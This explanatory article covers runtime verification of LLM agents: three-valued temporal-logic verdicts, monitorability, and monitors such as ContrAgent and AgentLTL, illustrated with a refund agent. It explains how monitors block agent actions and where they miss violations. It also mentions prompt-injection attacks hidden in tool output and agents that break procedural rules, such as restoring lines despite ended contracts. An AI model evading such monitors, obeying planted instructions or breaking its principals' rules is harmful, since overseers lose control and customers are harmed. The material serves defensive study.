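# Three-valued and typed verdicts in runtime verification of autonomous agents

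## What a runtime verifier does and why two verdicts are too few

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether one run of a system satisfies or violates a stated property, meaning a rule that people wrote beforehand. Researchers first applied it to ordinary software and to embedded controllers such as those in cars. More recently, they have applied it to autonomous agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools such as a database, a payment system or an e-mail account.

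*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, describes the usual set-up as a system, instrumentation and a monitor. Instrumentation is code that hooks into the system and records selected happenings as an ordered series of events, called the trace. The written rules form the specification. A verifier is any program that reads a trace and returns a verdict on a rule, and a monitor, in the narrower sense, is a verifier that a tool has generated from a formula. Whoever designs the instrumentation decides which events the trace contains, and this limits which rules a verifier can check. If the trace shows that an e-mail was sent but not what it said, no verifier can check a rule about the text from that trace alone.

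A verifier can work online, reading events as they occur, or offline, from a recording. An offline verifier usually has the complete run to work with, but only an online one can detect a problem while there is still time to intervene.

Either way, the verdict concerns only the run that took place. Testing also examines individual runs, but on inputs chosen in advance, whereas a verifier checks the runs that occur in actual use and can stay in place for as long as the system is in service. Proof in advance, of which model checking is the most automated form, covers every run that a mathematical model of the system allows, but holds only as far as the model fits the real system. Formally, a rule defines a set of acceptable traces. Runtime verification decides whether one trace belongs to that set, while model checking decides whether all the traces of a model do. The second problem is much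 harder. For nondeterministic finite automata, a standard way of representing such sets, Leucker and Schallhart give membership of one trace as NLOGSPACE-complete (solvable with very little memory) and inclusion of all traces as PSPACE-complete (no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case).

For agents built on language models, the missing model matters more than the cost. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats proof about a whole pipeline containing a language model as impractical at present, and runtime verification as a complement to it that cannot take its place. *VReAct* (2026), a design in which separate components check an agent's steps, is explicit that its checks decide conditions on a single execution and carry no formal guarantee about others. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found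 15 that check before execution, most of which need a finite workflow that somebody has fixed in advance. Another eight check at runtime. These can cope with plans that an agent makes up as it goes, but they cannot verify actions that the agent has not yet generated. (The review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine principal claims, so its counts are a better guide to what people build than to how well it works.)

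### Rules about order and time

Most rules for agents concern what may happen and when, and computer scientists sort them into two basic kinds. A safety rule has the form "this never happens". An agent that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing it does afterwards can repair the breach. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) defines φ as a safety property if every infinite trace that breaks φ has a finite beginning u such that no continuation of u satisfies φ. A liveness rule has the form "this eventually happens". No finite beginning of a trace can break it, because the event may still come. Adding a deadline turns a liveness rule into a safety rule. For example, "a reply eventually follows" becomes "a reply follows within ten events", which the agent breaks at the tenth event without a reply.

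Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual notation for such rules. Temporal logics are the most common formal basis in the review by Dantas and colleagues, used in 13 of the 38 studies. LTL adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not" (¬).

| Operator | Holds when | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later point | The agent never deletes the backup: G ¬delete |
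| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later point | The agent files its report sooner or later: F report |
| X p (next) | p holds at the very next point | The next event is a log-in: X login |
| p U q (until) | q happens at some point, and p holds at every point before it | The agent waits until approval arrives, and approval does arrive: wait U approval |
| p W q (weak until) | as for U, except that q may never happen, in which case p holds forever | The agent sends nothing before approval, and nothing at all if approval never comes: ¬send W approval |

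The X operator depends on how finely the instrumentation records events. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that should go from green to red. If a pedestrian presses the button in between, a carelessly written formula rejects a correct sequence. LTL's operators also cannot count, so, as *SoK* points out, a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window needs a more expressive language. The main difficulty for verdicts is that an LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, while a verifier only ever has a finite beginning of one.

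### A refund agent under four rules

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, one customer per run, and the shop has set it four rules.

| Rule | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No refund before an identity check | ¬refund W check |
| R2 | A confirmation eventually follows every refund | G (refund → F confirmation) |
| R3 | No customer data leaves the company | G ¬leak |
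| R4 | The reason given for the refund is adequate | none |

Writing even R1 as a formula requires a choice between W and U. Leucker and Schallhart use a formula of nearly the same shape, ¬p U init, for the requirement that nothing bad should happen before a program calls its initialising function. With U in place of W, R1 would also require the identity check to happen at some point, so the agent would violate it if a customer gave up before showing any identification, even though no money had moved. The English sentence hardly supports that reading, so W is the better choice.

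Now take a short trace:

1. The customer asks for a refund.
2. The agent checks the customer's identity, and the check succeeds.
3. The agent issues the refund and enters "item not as expected" as the reason.
4. The agent e-mails a file to an outside courier firm. The log holds the address and the file size but not the contents.

The run is still going. R1 is satisfied, since the check at event 2 came before the refund at event 3 and no later event can change that order. R1 can also be stated as a condition on the past, where an identity check must already have happened whenever the agent issues a refund. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that allows only conditions on the past or the present state, so a longer trace never overturns its verdicts.

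R2 has no such answer, because the confirmation may be the next event or may never come. Even if it arrives, the agent could issue another refund and leave that one unconfirmed. Bartocci and colleagues use this pattern, "whenever p, later q", as an example of a property for which a monitor may keep returning inconclusive verdicts for as long as the run lasts. The verdict on R2 is pending, meaning that it is undecided because the run is not over.

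Waiting does not help with R3. The log doesn't show whether the file sent to the courier contained customer data, and later events may never show it. The verdict is unverifiable, meaning that the rule is undecided because the verifier's evidence or method cannot settle it. R4 is also unverifiable, but for a different reason. The log contains the exact explanation given for the refund, and the refund has gone through, but "adequate" does not correspond to any event that code could look for. A person, or a language model in their place, has to judge it. Rules like this seem to be a minority, but not a negligible one. In the agent workflows that *Lean4Agent* (2026) evaluates, formal methods or external tools could check 1,302 of 1,460 yes-or-no conditions, and the remaining 158, about 11%, needed a language model's assessment.

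So after four events, only R1 has a yes-or-no answer.

### Calculating with a third value

If the shop wants one answer for all four rules together, it needs "and", "or" and "not" to work when some inputs are undecided. The standard truth tables for this come from the logician Stephen Cole Kleene and are called strong Kleene logic.

| A and B | B satisfied | B undecided | B violated |
|---|---|---|---|
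| **A satisfied** | satisfied | undecided | violated |
| **A undecided** | undecided | undecided | violated |
| **A violated** | violated | violated | violated |

| A or B | B satisfied | B undecided | B violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A satisfied** | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| **A undecided** | satisfied | undecided | undecided |
| **A violated** | satisfied | undecided | violated |

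| A | not A |
|---|---|
| satisfied | violated |
| undecided | undecided |
| violated | satisfied |

In Kleene's strong logic, an "and" or "or" with undecided inputs is decided only if every way of replacing them with "satisfied" or "violated" gives the same result. Equivalently, if the values are ranked violated < undecided < satisfied, "and" takes the lowest of its inputs and "or" takes the highest. On the trace above, "R1 and R2 and R3 and R4" is undecided. If the courier's file turns out to contain the customer's home address, R3 becomes violated and so does the whole conjunction, without anyone having to wait for the confirmation or argue about the reason. In Kleene's weak logic, any undecided input makes the whole result undecided, so a missing confirmation would leave the conjunction undecided even after a leak was proven.

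The strong tables occasionally give "undecided" where a more sophisticated method would find the answer. For example, "a confirmation follows, or no confirmation follows" is true of every possible run, but a verifier that evaluates the two halves separately gets "undecided" for each, and the table for "or" then gives "undecided" for the whole. This happens because the tables use only the values of the two halves and ignore that both are about the same event. A decided result is still correct whenever the inputs are correct.

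### When a verdict is sound

A decided verdict is sound when the evidence rules out the opposite verdict. Let C(u) be the set of all complete runs compatible with the trace u, whatever happens next and whatever the log left out. "Satisfied" is sound if every run in C(u) keeps the rule, and "violated" is sound if every run breaks it. If C(u) contains runs of both kinds, neither verdict is sound. This is the case for R3 after event 4, because the file held customer data in some compatible runs and only a parcel number in others.

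Leucker and Schallhart call this requirement for unfinished runs impartiality, and observe that a monitor needs at least three values to meet it. They add a second requirement, anticipation, under which the monitor must return a verdict once all continuations lead to it. Without anticipation, a verifier could always return "undecided", which would be sound but useless.

Bollig proves that once a monitor of this kind returns a sound verdict of true or false, it returns the same value on every extension of the trace. Further observations can only remove runs from C(u), so if all the runs in C(u) agree, those that remain will agree too. The shop can therefore act on a decided verdict knowing that event 50 will not reverse it. Soundness does not protect against false log entries or a formula that misstates the rule. Misstated rules are a particular concern when language models translate the rules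 into formulas. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of model-written translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language is not LTL, so the figures are only a rough guide here.

### What goes wrong with a forced yes or no

Many verifiers nevertheless return only pass or fail, so their designers must count undecided cases as one or the other. In the refund example, the run ends when the agent sends the confirmation at event 5. An audit then finds that the courier's file did include the customer's home address, and a human reviewer accepts the stated reason as adequate. The agent kept R1, R2 and R4 but broke R3.

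A verifier that counted undecided as a pass would have reported four passes after event 4, and its report would not have shown the leak. One that counted undecided as a failure would have reported three failures. Its verdict on R3 would have been correct only by luck, and its verdicts on R2 and R4 would have been wrong, because the agent kept both.

Counting undecided checks as passes or failures can change the totals a lot. Suppose that out of 100 checks, 60 end satisfied, 10 violated and 30 undecided, and that the agent broke the rule in three of the undecided ones. Counting the undecided checks as passes would report 10 violations instead of 13. It would also favour poor record-keeping, since a developer who logs less will see fewer violations. Counting them as failures would report 40 violations, 27 of them false, and would penalise any agent still waiting for a confirmation at the time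 of the check.

Bartocci and colleagues describe an older, two-valued convention for LTL on finite traces, under which "always" formulas are true and "eventually" formulas are false at the end of the trace. Under this convention, the refund agent after event 4, with no leak on record, passes R3 and fails R2, so both mistakes appear in one report. Leucker and Schallhart object to two values for much the same reason. They argue that it is misleading to call G ¬p true as long as p has not occurred, because the next observation may violate it.

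The objection to two verdicts is weaker once a run is over. Dantas and colleagues use a finite-trace reading for agents' plans because a plan is a finite sequence. Two values are enough when the run is complete, the log is full, and code can check the rules. For example, if the agent has stopped and no confirmation went out, R2 is broken. A verifier seldom has all three conditions while the agent is still working.

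## Verdicts on a run that has not finished

After four events of the refund run, the verdict on R2 was pending because the confirmation could still come. LTL3, a three-valued version of linear temporal logic, defines exactly when a monitor should give that answer. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, keep the formulas of LTL and change only what they mean on a finite trace. Let u be the trace so far and σ an infinite continuation of it, so that uσ is a complete run. The verdict on a formula φ after u is then:

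- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every σ;
- false, if uσ satisfies φ for no σ;
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

In LTL3, true corresponds to satisfied, false to violated and "?" to undecided. These verdicts apply the soundness condition to an unfinished run, assuming that the log has no missing events and only the future is unknown. LTL3 also meets the anticipation requirement. Because LTL3 uses no model of the agent, the possible continuations include runs that no sensible agent would produce, such as a thousand refunds in a row.

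### Building the monitor

Nobody can check infinitely many continuations one by one, so Bauer and colleagues compile the formula into a small machine that does the equivalent. The construction relies on Büchi automata. These are finite graphs that read infinite traces, and they accept a trace if some path through the graph visits an accepting state infinitely often. It has six steps:

1. Take the formula φ and write down its negation, ¬φ.
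2. Translate each of the two into a Büchi automaton.
3. For every state of both automata, check whether the automaton could still accept some infinite trace if it started there. This is the emptiness check, and it takes linear time.
4. Turn both into ordinary automata on finite traces, in which the accepting states are those that passed the check. The automaton for φ now accepts u if some continuation of u satisfies φ, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts u if some continuation breaks φ.
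5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each trace leads to exactly one state.
6. Run the two side by side as one product machine and merge any states that behave alike. The output is false if the automaton for φ rejects the trace, true if the automaton for ¬φ rejects it, and "?" if both accept.

The emptiness check lets the monitor return a verdict early. If no run can satisfy a rule φ, the initial state of the automaton for φ fails the check, and the monitor returns false before the first event. This is an easy way to catch a badly written rule.

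For R1, ¬refund W check, suppose that each event is a check, a refund or something else. The automaton for R1 has a waiting state and a state for "check done". It has no move for a refund that arrives while it is waiting. The automaton for the negation has a waiting state and a state for "refund came first", and no move for a check that arrives while it is waiting. All four states pass the emptiness check. The product machine has three states:

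| State | Output | After a check | After a refund | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | ? | Cleared | Breached | Waiting |
| Cleared | satisfied | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Breached | violated | Breached | Breached | Breached |

On the trace from the refund example, the customer's request leaves the machine waiting, the identity check at event 2 moves it to "satisfied", and the refund at event 3 changes nothing. If the agent had issued the refund at event 2, the verdict would have been "violated", and a check at event 3 could not have changed that. Bauer and colleagues also get a three-state machine when they apply the similar initialisation rule, ¬p U init, to the threads of a C++ program.

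R1 has the same LTL3 monitor whether it is written with W or U. The two formulas disagree only about runs in which neither a check nor a refund ever happens, and no finite trace can rule out a later check or refund. The choice between them therefore matters only once somebody declares the session over.

Steps 2 and 5 of the construction can each enlarge the automaton exponentially, so the monitor for a formula of length n may need a number of states that is doubly exponential in n. Some formulas have no smaller deterministic monitor. The paper's implementation avoids the second exponential increase by skipping step 5. Instead, it keeps a list of the states the nondeterministic automaton could currently be in and updates the list at each event. Rules as short as R1 stay far below the worst case.

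### A rule that never gets a verdict

LTL3 works much less well for R2, G (refund → F confirmation), because its verdict is always "?". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses the same pattern, with requests and acknowledgements, as its example of such a rule. After any finite trace, R2 fails if every later event is a refund and holds if every later event is a confirmation. Both continuations are always possible, so no finite trace settles R2. Applying the six steps to R2 produces a machine with a single state, whose output is "?", so the machine doesn't record whether a refund is waiting for its confirmation.

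This changes if R2 has a deadline, such as requiring a confirmation within the ten events after each refund, which LTL can express with repeated use of X. The monitor now has twelve states: one for "nothing outstanding", ten for the number of events since the oldest unconfirmed refund, and one for "violated". In the example, the agent issues the refund at event 3, so the verdict becomes "violated" at event 13 if no confirmation has come by then.

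There is still no state with the output "satisfied", because the agent's next refund could always go unconfirmed. A session that stays open can therefore fail the rule but never finally pass it. To get a final pass, the shop has to close the session or write a narrower rule. For example, "The first refund gets its confirmation within ten events" is satisfied as soon as that confirmation goes out.

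The deadline also makes the rule stricter than the shop's original rule. If the confirmation arrives at the eleventh event, the agent has broken the rule even though the customer has the confirmation. The number of events is also a poor measure of how long the customer waited. Bauer and colleagues extend their definition to TLTL, a version of LTL with clocks, in which a deadline can be a length of time, but monitors for TLTL are considerably harder to build.

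### Presumably true and presumably false

RV-LTL, also by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, handles R2 without changing the rule. It keeps the two decided verdicts of LTL3 and splits "?" in two. Where LTL3 returns "?", the monitor evaluates the formula as if the run had ended at that point, using the two-valued reading of LTL for finite traces. The verdict is "presumably true" if the formula holds and "presumably false" otherwise.

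| Event | R2 under LTL3 | R2 under RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer asks for a refund | ? | presumably true |
| 2. Identity check succeeds | ? | presumably true |
| 3. Agent issues the refund | ? | presumably false |
| 4. Agent e-mails a file to the courier | ? | presumably false |
| 5. Agent sends the confirmation | ? | presumably true |

For R2, "presumably false" means that a confirmation is outstanding, which is useful information that LTL3 loses. RV-LTL also separates the two versions of R1. Before any check or refund, ¬refund W check is presumably true and ¬refund U check is presumably false, because only the second requires a check to happen.

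The price is that a presumptive verdict can change at the next event. Amjad and colleagues point out that RV-LTL gives no guarantee of soundness for these answers, and describe it as an ad hoc layering of one logic on another. An agent that issued a refund one event ago has done nothing wrong, yet R2 is presumably false. A shop could reasonably use the verdict to send a reminder, but blocking the agent because of it would make little sense. The verdict "presumably true" on R3 is weak in a different way, since it means only that no leak has appeared in the log so far. (Some agent verifiers use presumptive values for another purpose, to mark a verdict that came from a heuristic.)

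### Which rules a monitor can decide

Bauer and colleagues classify finite traces in a way that can show, before deployment, that R2 will never get a verdict. A good prefix is a trace after which LTL3 returns true, and a bad prefix is one after which it returns false. An ugly prefix is one that no further events can turn into a good or a bad one, so the operator may as well switch the monitor off. A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix, which means that a true or false verdict is still possible after any finite trace. R2 is not monitorable, because even the empty trace is an ugly prefix for it.

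All safety rules are monitorable, and so are all guarantee (or co-safety) rules, whose satisfaction always shows after finitely many events. Bauer and colleagues use the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p to show that monitoring also works for other rules, contrary to the common belief that it suits only safety rules. If p means "the agent reads", q means "it drafts" and r means "it gets approval", the rule allows reading and drafting until approval comes, or reading alone for ever. It is not a safety rule, because an agent that drafts for ever breaks it without producing a bad prefix. Nor is it a guarantee rule, because an agent that reads for ever satisfies it without producing a good prefix. It is still monitorable, because at any moment approval would satisfy it and an event of some other kind, such as sending an e-mail, would break it.

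A finer classification, by Klaus Havelund and Doron Peled, asks about violation and satisfaction separately. A rule is always finitely refutable if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix, sometimes finitely refutable if only some such runs do, and never finitely refutable if none do. The same three grades apply to satisfaction and good prefixes. Applied to the shop's rules, the definitions give the following:

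| Rule | Finitely refutable | Finitely satisfiable | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with W | always | sometimes | yes |
| R1 with U | sometimes | always | yes |
| R2 | never | never | no |
| R2 with a ten-event deadline | always | never | yes |
| R3, G ¬leak | always | never | yes |
| R1 and R2 as one formula | sometimes | never | no |

The last row shows the risk of combining rules into one formula. At the start of a run the conjunction can still fail, because the agent might issue a refund without a check. Once the check has happened, R1 is settled and only R2 remains, so no later event can decide the conjunction. Amjad and colleagues (2026) call such a rule weakly monitorable, meaning that it has at least one good or bad prefix. At the other end of their hierarchy are strongly monitorable rules, such as "the next event is a log-in", which reach a decided verdict on every run after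 finitely many events. Amjad and colleagues prove that the strongly monitorable rules are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee rules. They also prove that combining monitorable rules (in the sense of Bauer and colleagues) with "and", "or" or "not" always gives a monitorable rule, whereas the conjunction of two weakly monitorable rules may be entirely undecidable at runtime. R2 is therefore the reason the conjunction in the table can become undecidable, and the shop would do better to run one monitor per rule.

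An undecided verdict can still be informative when a rule has more than two possible values. In *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez extend the classification to such rules according to which values a monitor can rule out. A value is finitely dismissible on a run if, after some finite part of the run, no continuation can produce it. When the only values are true and false, refuting a rule means dismissing "true" and satisfying it means dismissing "false", so the classification reduces to Havelund and Peled's grades.

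Suppose the shop wants to know the largest refund in a run. After a refund of 40 euros, the monitor can dismiss every value below 40, but it can never dismiss a higher one, because a larger refund may follow. In the terms of Gorostiaga and Sánchez, this is a guarantee property with respect to the lower values and a liveness property with respect to the higher ones. The final figure stays open while the session does, but if the limit is 30, the monitor already knows that the agent has exceeded it. There is one complication when the number of possible values is infinite. If the refunds keep growing for ever, the monitor eventually dismisses each finite maximum, yet no finite trace proves that the maximum is infinite. (Robust LTL, another logic with extra truth values, grades how badly a run breaks a rule.)

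### What "?" means

LTL3 defines the verdict on a whole formula by reference to ordinary LTL, and, as with the Kleene tables, the verdicts on the parts do not always determine it. Before any event has happened, F a ∨ F ¬a ("a occurs at some point, or something other than a occurs at some point") is true, while F b ∨ F ¬c is inconclusive, even though each half of each formula has the verdict "?". Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 cannot be defined step by step from the parts of a formula.

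Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, show that this holds only if one computes a formula's truth value from the truth values of its parts. They instead give each formula two sets of finite and infinite traces, one containing the traces that establish it and the other those that refute it. To find the traces that establish "A or B", they take the union of the two establishing sets and then add every trace whose infinite continuations all lie in that union. For "a or something other than a", the union contains every trace with at least one event. It lacks the empty trace but contains all of that trace's infinite continuations, so they add the empty trace, and the formula is true from the start. For F b ∨ F ¬c, they don't add the empty trace, because one of its infinite continuations has c and no b at every event and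 so lies outside the union.

On this account, "?" means the trace has no truth value, because it belongs to neither set. The 2024 paper proves that the new semantics agrees with the original definition of LTL3 and corresponds exactly to ordinary LTL. The 2026 paper adds the hierarchy of monitorable rules. The authors checked all the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program.

Many tools use formula progression instead of automata. After each event, the tool rewrites the rule into what must still hold for the remaining events. For R1, an identity check turns the formula into "true", a refund turns it into "false", and any other event leaves it unchanged. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives the LTL3 verdict, provided that the tool detects every formula that has become trivially true or false. Simplifiers that use only a formula's syntax miss some of these. For example,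 (X a) ∨ (X ¬a) is true of every run, but a simple tool detects this only after another event. An incomplete simplifier never produces a wrong verdict, but it can return "?" for longer than necessary.

### ContrAgent

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks the tool calls of language-model agents. Each rule is a contract with two formulas. The assumption states what the agent's environment must provide, such as a policy service that returns valid authorisations. The guarantee states what the agent must do in return, for example keep refunds within the authorised limit. Both formulas use LTL on finite traces, because every session ends. They are built from tests that code can carry out, such as whether the agent called a given tool or how large an argument is.

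A contract has one of three values, ordered 0 < e < 1:

| Value | During the session | When the session has ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FAIL) | The agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, and the assumption may still hold | The assumption held and the guarantee did not |
| e (ACTIVE) | Neither formula has failed for good | Both held |
| 1 (IDLE) | The environment has broken the assumption beyond repair | The assumption did not hold |

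The top value means that the contract no longer binds the agent because the environment failed to do its part, not that the agent kept the rule. An agent that complies perfectly has the value e throughout, and so does an agent that still owes the customer a confirmation, so during a session e covers both "satisfied" and "pending". Xiao and colleagues note that ACTIVE does not imply that every required action has happened.

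ContrAgent summarises many contracts as a pair of values, the highest environment value and the lowest agent value among them. An environment value of 1 means that at least one assumption has failed, and an agent value of 0 means that the agent has broken at least one guarantee. The normal state is (e, e), and ContrAgent blocks the first event that would lead to any other state. In one example, the agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars when the limit is 42. This would permanently violate the guarantee, so ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves.

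ContrAgent handles open obligations separately. A rule like R2 stays at e throughout the session, whether or not a refund is unconfirmed. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent sends the agent a message for each guarantee still pending, requesting the missing action. If the agent doesn't perform it, the value becomes 0. For rules that require a particular call immediately after a trigger, ContrAgent prompts the agent at once and rejects any other action. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the guarantee is a safety rule and the assumption holds, the verdicts during and at the end of the session agree on whether the agent failed. R2 is not a safety rule, so it needs the final check. Because ContrAgent evaluates its formulas by progression, its reports of a permanent violation are sound but sometimes late.

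The main live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent must follow a written procedure. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that ended with a correct refusal or block.

| Set-up | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
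|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model as the agent, safety fell to 45% when the procedure was only in the prompt and stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, but ContrAgent's success rate dropped from 90% to 68%. In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models and caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. They attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover, because reading the most important event almost perfectly would have added only 0.3 percentage points. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on less than 1% of safe runs.

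The other three tests used recorded runs:

- On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts relied on the benchmark's own reference solutions to determine which recipients were legitimate, and a real deployment would have no such list. A second version reached 1.7%, but it had learned its contracts from the same attacks on which the authors then tested it.
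- R-Judge contains 571 agent records with labels for unsafe behaviour. ContrAgent was right in 97.0% of the cases that it flagged and found 87.0% of the unsafe ones. The resulting F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for people.
- On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all of four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. It never did so while also keeping every procedural rule. Almost all of its successful runs broke one rule, against combining text for the user with a tool call in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks on which it passed both tests rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

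All of these results come from the system's developers, two of whom list an affiliation with Sponsio Labs, the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of. The results mostly measure blocking and final scores, so they are better evidence for the decided verdicts than for the handling of pending ones, such as whether agents respond to the reminder at the end of a session.

### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) has no explicit third value, but it makes a similar distinction by sorting the rules. It records each tool call with its name, arguments, result and position, and writes rules in a version of LTL that can also quantify over data. In plain LTL, a single confirmation satisfies R2 for every refund outstanding at the time. An AgentLTL rule can avoid this by requiring that, for every refund number in the trace, the agent sends a confirmation carrying that number.

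Before each call, AgentLTL adds the proposed call to the trace and checks the rules that it can enforce at that point. A rule is enforceable if it has a bad prefix. R1 has one, and so does a deadline once its window has passed. AgentLTL defers rules like "a confirmation eventually follows" until the run is complete, when every rule is either true or false. During the run, it has to test whether a rule has failed for good, because many of its basic conditions are false until something happens. For example, "the check comes before the refund" is false as long as either call is missing, so a tool that blocked calls whenever this condition was false would stop the agent before its first step. The built-in deadline condition measures from the first call of the first tool, so on its own it would cover only the shop's first refund.

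At the end of a run, AgentLTL computes a compliance score, which is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If R1 has weight 4 and R2 has weight 3, an agent that keeps R1 but breaks R2 by forgetting the confirmation scores 4/7, or about 0.57. Whoever writes the rules chooses the weights, and Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that this choice strongly affects the score. In their benchmark, rules on the order and number of calls carry about 73% of the weight.

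That benchmark has twelve procedures at five levels of difficulty, with loops, branches and lists to process. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as "tool_a", so that a model cannot guess the procedure from them. Seven models each made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, AgentLTL only scored the finished run. In "block-and-warn", it blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

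| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models and slightly lowered it for the other two. The paper calls soft-block the worst setting for four models, but by these figures it is the worst for three. Soft-block probably does poorly because an agent whose run has ended cannot correct its mistake or finish what it still had to do. So even a correct "violated" verdict can reduce compliance if the response is too severe.

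Compliance and accuracy often did not go together. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly but had a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B answered 43.3% correctly and had a compliance score of 0.874.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On procedures it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. The score made up half of the training reward, and the other half came from correct answers and similarity to a reference run. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the score, and it involved only one model.

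A last experiment shows how a two-valued verdict can mislead even on a finished run. Agents answered questions about 16 software repositories, and the rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. Telling the models to answer only from retrieved evidence increased the share of answers that satisfied the rule, but for the two larger models, most of the increase consisted of refusals. A refusal contains no names, file paths or numbers, so it automatically satisfies the rule and receives the same verdict as a well-supported answer.

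## Verdicts when the verifier sees only part of the run

LTL3 and the monitors built on it assume that the log is complete and only the future is unknown. The shop's log already violated this assumption at event 4, when it recorded an e-mailed file but not its contents. Suppose the gap is larger and the log covers e-mails but not uploads. In one run, the agent e-mails a parcel number to the courier and stops. In another, it sends the same e-mail and also uploads the customer list to an outside server. The two logs are identical, but the agent kept R3 in the first run and broke it in the second. Any decided verdict that a verifier returns for this log will be wrong about one of the runs.

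Huang (2026) gives the general result in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*. Let q(z) be what the verifier observes of a run z, and let f(z) be true if the run keeps the rule and false if it breaks it. A function h from observations to verdicts that is right about every run exists exactly when f has the same value on any two runs with the same observation. If h is always right, two runs with the same observation get the same verdict, so f has the same value on both. Conversely, if f has the same value on all runs with the same observation, h can return that value.

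The result holds however h works, so a cleverer program or a larger language model does not help. A model might infer from earlier examples that the agent uploaded nothing, and might usually be right, but its verdict would not be sound. Only better instrumentation or reliable knowledge of how the system behaves can distinguish the two runs.

### Rules sorted by the information they need

Huang uses this result to sort rules by who could decide them: an assessor who reads the log afterwards, the agent itself, or a gate that inspects each tool call before it runs.

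| Position | Information | Example of a rule it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The complete log of a finished run | A diagnostic test follows every repair |
| Agent | Everything it has read and written so far, and the action it proposes | Every action rests on facts that nothing has since contradicted |
| Gate | The same as the agent, but it can only refuse tool calls | The agent does not restore a phone line if an earlier record showed that the contract had ended |

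The agent can decide every rule that the gate can, and the assessor can decide every rule that the agent can, provided that the log is good enough to reconstruct the information the agent had. The gate cannot enforce the rule about diagnostic tests, because refusing calls does not make an action happen. Checking the agent's example rule requires a program to extract the facts and their connections from the conversation, so the check is exact only for what that program extracted.

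Rewording a rule can move it from one position to another. The rule "Once a record shows an ended contract, the agent never restores that line" depends on what the agent does after the record, so nobody can decide it mid-run. The gate's version in the table depends on what happened before the restoration. Both versions give the same verdict on every finished run, but a gate can enforce only the second, and only if the record is still in the agent's context.

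None of the three can decide whether a run follows the rule "the agent never restores a line whose contract has actually ended". The record may be out of date or missing, so two runs can look the same even though the contracts differ. Huang checked the version of the rule about records on 456 published runs of τ²-bench, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet served customers of a phone company. A record showed an ended contract in 32 runs. The agent restored the line anyway in 30 of them, and the benchmark scored 22 of those as successes. Huang then replayed the recorded calls through a gate, which refused all 30 restorations. The rule about the actual contracts remained unchecked because no source of evidence showed their true state.

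Four of the twenty rules in the same study depended on the benchmark's description of the customer's fault, which the assessor has but the agent never sees. Some rules cannot be checked even with a perfect log of the run. For example, checking "the agent treats similar customers alike" requires comparing several runs.

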